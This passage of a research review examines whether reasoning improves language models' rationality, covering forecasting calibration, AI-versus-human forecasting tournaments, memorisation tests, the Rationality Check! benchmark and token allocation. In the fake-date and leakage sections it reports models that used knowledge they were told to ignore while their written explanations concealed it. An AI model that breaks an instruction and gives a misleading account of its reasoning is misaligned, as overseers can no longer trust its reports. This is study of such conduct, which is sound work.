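| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Yes | Future events | Better than at low effort with Think&Search, little change with AuditForecast |
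| Mei and colleagues | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | Settled answers | Better on average, worse on hard factual questions |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Experts' labels | More overconfident, at modest budgets |

Search is a plausible explanation, because it gives a model new information to reason about. When GPT-5.5 ran without fresh news, its repeated revisions made it overconfident, which supports this explanation. But search was not enough on its own, because GPT-5.5 scored very badly when it had search but no reasoning. It was not necessary either, as calibration on the science questions improved without it. Lacombe and colleagues found that search raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 45.0% to 88.3%, but this is weak evidence about forecasting, because the model may have found the missing labels in the public IPCC reports, where they are printed at the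 end of the same sentences.

The effect of model generation can't be separated from the other differences between the studies. The models in the two favorable studies are about a year newer than those in the two less favorable ones, and nobody ran the old models on the new tasks. Newer models may have learned to state better probabilities, but GPT-5.5's wrong answers show that they are still overconfident.

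**A stated scoring rule** could help a reasoning model choose its probabilities. Goel and colleagues included the formula in the prompt and explained that a negative score is worse than not answering. From the formula, a model can work out that it should give a probability of 25% to an answer with a 25% chance of being right. Nel only told the models to be calibrated. However, GPT-5.5 without reasoning did very badly with the same formula in its prompt, and AuditForecast worked well with a prompt that asked for a calibrated probability but gave no scoring rule. The formula may still help a reasoning model, but no study tested the two together.

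Question type is the best-supported explanation, because Mei and colleagues found opposite effects on different question sets with the same models and prompts. Longer reasoning helps a model work out the answer to a science problem, so accuracy rises and the stated confidence becomes more justified. When a question asks for an obscure name or date that the model never learned, reasoning can't supply the answer. Longer reasoning then adds arguments for a guess, which can raise confidence but not accuracy.

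Forecasting questions fall between the two. Reasoning can't reveal who will win an election, but a forecaster can reason about how often similar events happen, how much time is left and how strong the evidence is. AuditForecast makes the model do this explicitly. This would explain why reasoning helped GPT-5.5 so much when it had new evidence to weigh, and why the model became overconfident when it stopped receiving any.

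A direct test would use the same future events in every condition, with reasoning turned on or off, and would separately vary access to search and the scoring rule in the prompt. Goel and colleagues have built most of what this test would need.

### AI forecasters against professionals in late 2026

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as skilled human forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular bot tournament in which a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the professionals with a team of the ten best bots, using a score that is negative when the professionals did better.

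| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = .935). Individual professionals still took the top four places, ahead of every individual bot, and six of the top ten, down from nine the previous season.

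Other comparisons have had similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. The Cup is open to people and bots. De Neufville works with a company that entered one of the agents. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

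In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes what this result means. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It argues that many of the benchmark's questions can be answered from sports databases or climate records, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, while its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. It also objects that models may copy market prices, and notes that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that repeats the market's price would indeed look accurate without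 forecasting anything itself.

These results do not show how much reasoning affected the bots' performance, because both the questions and the bots changed between seasons. The bot team did worst against the professionals in the first half of 2025, when reasoning models were already available, and improved later.

A tournament bot's performance also depends a great deal on how developers build it. The software around the model, known as a scaffold, searches for information, writes the prompts and combines the answers. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, though Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that several people in the field consider this too low. Winning bots used an average of 1.7 distinct research sources, while the others used 1.0. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored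 −12.1 against the professionals, compared with −0.3 for the top ten.

Most winning bots also average several forecasts, limit how extreme a probability can be, and adjust the final number to correct for known overconfidence. This adjustment can improve a score without changing the model's reasoning. In the worked example above, a program that replaced every 90% with 70% would lower the Brier score from 0.25 back to 0.21.

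## What a rationality score measures

Scores on the other tests can also mislead. A model may have memorized the answer, or the researchers may have chosen a debatable standard. An average can hide changes in opposite directions, and a questionnaire may measure how a model describes itself instead of how it decides. Even a good test of answers does not show whether the model used reasoning where reasoning helped.

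### Models that recognise the experiment

The market experiment in *Machine Spirits* was first published in 2008, so the models' training data may have included it. To check for this, the researchers searched the models' justifications for revealing words, such as "Hommes", the name of the original study's first author. They also showed each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from, what its main result was and how high the bubbles rose.

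| Model | Used revealing words | Named the experiment | Knew the main result | Knew the bubbles' height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | Yes | No |
| The other ten | No | No | No | No |

The researchers conclude that memorisation does not explain their main results. No model recalled that the bubbles had peaked near 1,000, and none reproduced the human results exactly. This is good evidence that the models did not copy the human bubbles, but weaker evidence that they did not remember the rational forecast. All three models that kept the price at or near 60 are among the five that recognised something.

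However, recognizing the experiment was not enough to prevent a bubble, since o3 named it and still formed one in every run. Any model could also calculate the fundamental value from the instructions without having read the study.

Memorization is less likely to distort the comparison of Qwen3-14B with reasoning on and off. The model showed no sign of having memorized the experiment, and both conditions used the same weights, so they had the same stored information. If a model has memorized a test, even a comparison with the same weights can mislead, because reasoning may help the model retrieve the memorized material.

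### Economic history that the model has already seen

Memory is a bigger problem when researchers test forecasts on past economic data. In *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no web access, for quarterly US statistics going back to the 1940s. The table shows its typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
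|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The model reproduced recent unemployment and inflation figures almost exactly, but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP and industrial production. Crane and colleagues then told it to act as a forecaster with only the information available at the time. Its errors were modestly larger than without this restriction, and similar to or somewhat smaller than those of professional forecasters. Such small errors could reflect skill, but they could also arise if the model was unable to keep memorized outcomes from affecting its forecasts.

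The researchers tested for leakage more directly by asking the model for each quarter's GDP growth and telling it not to use later information. They then checked whether its errors were related to surprises in the next quarter's growth, meaning the gap between actual growth and the professionals' forecast. A simple comparison showed no relationship. But after they controlled for current and past growth and for the professionals' forecast, the model's estimate for the current quarter was higher when the next quarter turned out stronger than expected. Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because professional forecasts are not fully rational, so part of each surprise may have been predictable.

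Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, used a simpler method. They gave a model the same economic statistics twice and changed only the dates. One prompt gave the real date, such as November 2008, and the other gave a false one, February 2030. Both prompts set a cutoff three years before the real date and told the model to use no later knowledge except the statistics provided. A model that follows this instruction should make the same forecasts in both cases.

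They tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt. None of these is a reasoning model, although the prompt asked for an explanation before the forecast. All three failed the test for interest rates, inflation and GDP growth. The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. For example, given the statistics for May 2021, every model forecast higher growth under the real date, because the date let it use information about the economy's recovery from the pandemic.

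A model can fail this test without having used the outcome. For example, the prompt told models to ignore the pandemic, which a forecaster in May 2021 would have known about. In a second test, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the cutoff to the forecast date so that models could use such background. The models failed again, but this test cannot separate knowledge of the situation from knowledge of what happened next. The clearest evidence that models used knowledge of what happened next is in individual answers. When Qwen3 forecast inflation as of August 2008, it cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

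Background knowledge may make a model's record on past data overstate how well it will forecast, because its training data includes a great deal about 2021 but nothing about the months after training.

Researchers can avoid both problems by asking only about events after a model's release, but this leaves little data, since there are only four quarterly GDP figures a year. Newly generated series, like those in the autoregressive experiment, avoid both problems without this limit. A model may still have learned the general method for forecasting such series, but applying a known method to new numbers is a legitimate skill.

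Changing the details of a well-known puzzle is a weaker safeguard. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, did this for three popular tests. In one puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is when it covered half the lake. The intuitive answer is 24 days, but the correct answer is 47. The researchers changed 48 to 24, which makes the correct answer 23. Across eight models, scores on the original and changed questions were similar, so the models did not simply recite "47", but they could still have learned to subtract one day.

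### Is departing from expected value an error?

One question in the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues offers a choice between nothing and a gamble with a 50% chance of winning $80 and a 50% chance of losing $50. The gamble is worth $15 on average, and the benchmark counts a model that declines it as loss-averse and therefore less rational. But expected utility theory permits risk aversion, so declining is not necessarily an error.

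Suppose an agent's utility is the logarithm of its total wealth, W. It should accept the gamble if

(W + 80)(W − 50) > W²

which is true when W is above about $133. An agent with $100 should decline, and one with $1,000 should accept. So the benchmark's scoring is reasonable for anyone with ordinary savings, because at small stakes even a fairly risk-averse agent should come close to maximising expected money. It is much less reasonable for large stakes. It is also unclear what wealth a language model should assume when the prompt says only to act like a survey participant.

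The benchmark's treatment of patience is harder to defend, because it counts a stronger preference for later, larger rewards as more rational. How much someone values next year relative to today is usually a matter of taste, like risk aversion. Inconsistent choices between earlier and later rewards would be better evidence of irrationality.

### Distance from people and distance from the norm

Zhou and colleagues colour-code their main results by whether a model scores higher or lower than people. A model can beat people and still be far from the rational norm. In one task, the respondent chooses which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. On the abstract version, people score 0.19 out of 1 and GPT-4o scores 0.33, so GPT-4o beats people even though it gets most of the answers wrong.

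A model can also differ from people without being closer to the norm. On a test of the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events, people score 0.59, while o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 all score 0. Some models may have reversed a human bias in the vignettes, and a model that does this can be as far from the right answer as people are.

Similarity to people is still worth measuring if researchers want models to stand in for people in simulations. Qwen3-14B forms speculative bubbles, which make it look irrational but also make it a better stand-in for human traders than an agent with rational expectations would be.

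### What goes into a composite score

*Rationality Check!* combines questionnaires, puzzles and games from six fields. The table shows what they contain and what raises a model's score.

| Field | Main contents | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Questionnaires on self-reflection, emotion and enjoyment of thinking | Claiming to reflect, control emotions and enjoy hard thinking |
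| Cognitive science | Thinking-style questionnaires, reasoning problems, bias tests | Correct answers, less bias and claiming to think analytically |
| Decision-making | A decision-style questionnaire, bias tests | Less bias and claiming a rational style |
| Economics | Risk questionnaires, tests of overconfidence, loss aversion, patience and other biases | Less risk-taking, less loss aversion, more patience |
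| Game theory | An auction, a number-guessing game, the prisoner's dilemma, contributions to a shared fund | Playing the equilibrium strategy |
| Collective rationality | Games that reward cooperation, group problem-solving | Higher payoffs and correct group answers |

Some parts of the score reward opposite behavior. A model that avoids every gamble gains points on the risk questionnaires, where less risk-taking counts as more rational, but loses points on the $80 gamble.

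A model's tendency to cooperate can affect its score in a similar way. In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 40 points each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator earns 12. When the game has one round or a known number of rounds, the equilibrium is always to defect, so the score is the share of rounds in which the model defects. When the game has no fixed end, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, and it earns more than mutual defection. Both scoring rules follow from game theory, and a skilled player could do well under both. But a model that always cooperates scores 0 when the number of rounds is known and scores well when the game has no fixed end.

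This may help explain two of the benchmark's main results. Most models were less rational than people in game theory, while almost all were more rational than people in games of cooperation and coordination. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the game theory tasks are too complex for most models. But a general tendency to cooperate would also lower scores in the prisoner's dilemma and the shared-fund games, even if the models understood them perfectly.

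The benchmark compares reasoning and non-reasoning models only in its cognitive science part, and the comparison shows how much an average can leave out. Each figure in the table is the reasoning model's score minus its non-reasoning counterpart's.

| Part of the score | o1 vs GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 vs V3 | R1-Qwen-32B vs Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract card problem | +0.67 | 0.00 | +0.67 |
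| Finding the odd set of letters | +0.43 | −0.06 | +0.13 |
| Causal reasoning | +0.33 | +0.06 | +0.25 |
| Judging arguments by logic, not belief | +0.25 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| Resisting the illusion of control | −0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Not choosing to avoid regret | 0.00 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated rational thinking | −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.31 |
| Average of all 17 parts | +0.09 | −0.04 | +0.06 |

o1 and R1-Qwen-32B improved on all four reasoning tasks in the table but did much worse on the illusion of control. A different mix of tests could easily have made their overall gains larger or removed them.

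DeepSeek-R1's lower average than V3's is weak evidence that reasoning made it less rational. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reasoning models sometimes overthink, but about four-fifths of the gap between R1 and V3 comes from regret and self-rated rational thinking. Without those two parts, R1 would score 0.77 and V3 0.78. All the models' regret scores are multiples of a third, so the difference in regret may come from a single question. R1 and V3 also differ in training, which could explain the gap.

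The best argument for an overall score is that models that did well in one field usually did well in others. Larger models also generally scored higher. But the main set of models ranged from a small 2023 model to GPT-4o, a range so wide that differences in general ability would produce this pattern in almost any set of tests. The overall score may therefore be a fair way to tell which of two very different models is more capable, but it is a poor way to detect the effect of reasoning within one model.

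### How a model describes its decisions

In several parts of the benchmark, a model describes itself. One of these, the decision-style questionnaire, covers five styles: rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous. Every model rated itself as more rational than people rate themselves. Yet most also described themselves as avoidant (putting decisions off) and spontaneous (making them on the spur of the moment). This may be because the models tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown.

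Two questionnaires gave opposite results on the same trait. All models except GPT-4 rated themselves as more intuitive than people do on the thinking-style questionnaire, but most models other than Qwen's rated themselves as less intuitive than people do on the decision-style questionnaire.

Self-ratings also did not match performance. Qwen2.5-32B gave itself the maximum score for rational thinking but scored 0.33 on the abstract card problem, while R1-Qwen-32B rated itself 0.69 and scored 1. In all three pairs in the table above, the reasoning model gave itself the lower rating, so including this questionnaire counted against the reasoning models whether or not they reasoned better.

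Questionnaires like these provide some evidence of how rational people are. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which people who enjoy thinking also make more rational decisions. That relationship may not hold for a model, which can produce a plausible self-description unrelated to its choices. Researchers would need to compare each model's self-description with its choices before using the description as evidence of rationality.

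### Written reasoning and the process behind the answer

A written reasoning trace is closer to the decision than a questionnaire is, but it can still omit what affected the answer. In the fake-date experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 was given the statistics for November 2008 and wrote that weak growth was a greater danger than inflation, citing the low interest rate. Eliseev and Seleznev note that such explanations look reasonable and rarely show knowledge the model was not supposed to use. But when the prompt gave the date as 2030, the same model rated inflation the greater danger from the same numbers, so the date had affected the forecast in a way the explanation did not show.

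The prompt may have encouraged this omission by telling the model not to use later knowledge, since mentioning such knowledge would have revealed that the model had broken the instruction. The example also comes from an explanation in the visible answer, so it does not show how often reasoning tokens omit similar information.

The leakage test in *Machine Spirits* gives similar evidence. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 never used any of the revealing words in their justifications, but both could name the experiment when asked. Mentioning the experiment is therefore good evidence that a model knows it, but not mentioning it is only weak evidence that the model doesn't. The two models may not have used this knowledge, in which case their justifications left out nothing important.

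Reasoning tokens can affect an answer even when they describe its causes badly. For instance, turning on reasoning produced bubbles in Qwen3-14B's market. Researchers can use reasoning traces to find possible explanations, such as non-linear extrapolation, but they need to test them by changing the prompt or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

### Spending reasoning where it pays

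The standards so far apply to a model's answers. Resource rationality also takes into account the computation used to reach them. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) traces the idea to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s on decisions made with limited time, memory and computation. In a more recent version, a rational agent maximises the expected value of its decision minus a penalty for the computation behind it. It should keep reasoning only while the expected improvement outweighs the penalty for the extra tokens.

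Hu and colleagues found some evidence that models adapt in this way. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen models 3,000 puzzles. Each puzzle had 3 to 16 variables, two of which determined an outcome, and the model had to identify that pair from a set of trials. It could test one pair at a time, or go through the trials and eliminate every pair that did not fit. Models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables, and shifted towards elimination as the number of variables grew. Elimination can rule out many pairs at once, and 16 variables make 120 pairs. The shift was smaller or absent on puzzles where each trial ruled out few pairs.

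The models also wrote more when there were more variables or trials. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy stayed near perfect, while DeepSeek-V3's fell on the hardest kinds of puzzle. However, each puzzle was separate, so using more tokens on one didn't leave fewer for the others. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that longer reasoning might reflect a model's difficulty in keeping track of the problem rather than a decision to make more effort.

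A stricter test makes the model choose between problems. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model saw every question and its point value at the start, had one token budget for the whole exam, and could skip questions or answer them in any order.

Suppose an exam has a budget of 8,000 tokens, with one 12-point question that takes all 8,000 and four 10-point questions that take 2,000 each. A model that starts with the 12-point question earns 12 points, while one that skips it and answers the other four earns 40. A good allocation depends on each question's points per token and the model's chance of answering it correctly.

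The table shows how the models allocated their tokens. The first three rows are correlations with the number of tokens spent on a question. The last row compares the models' exam scores with their scores when they answered each question separately with an equal share of the budget.

| Average of seven models | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
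| Greater difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Higher point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Score compared with an equal split | +2.6 points | −0.4 points | −5.0 points |

The models mostly worked through the exam in order, put a lot of effort into the early questions and almost ignored how many points each question was worth. On 20-question exams, all seven would have done better by dividing their effort equally among the questions. Part of that difference may arise because answering questions separately also prevents them from interfering with each other.

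Fan and colleagues also gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, to see which ones it could solve and how many tokens each took. In one set of 10-question exams, 32% of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the model got wrong even with this larger limit. Some waste is unavoidable, because a model can't predict with certainty which questions it will fail. But the questions it worked on matched those with the most points per token no better than chance.

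These results are compatible with those of Hu and colleagues. The models spent more on harder questions once they started them, but they were not good at choosing which questions were worth starting.

Strong models can get good scores without good allocation. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, the two strongest models in the study, scored well when easy questions came first and were worth the most, because answering in order was then close to the best strategy. When Fan and colleagues put the hardest questions first and kept the point values the same, both models still mostly worked in order, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 points on average.

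Telling models to plan helped them spread their effort more evenly, but it didn't lead them to direct more of it to the questions worth the most points. On 20-question exams, the five smaller open models made a serious attempt at 54% of the questions with this instruction, up from 40% without it. But the correlation between the tokens spent on a question and its point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08.
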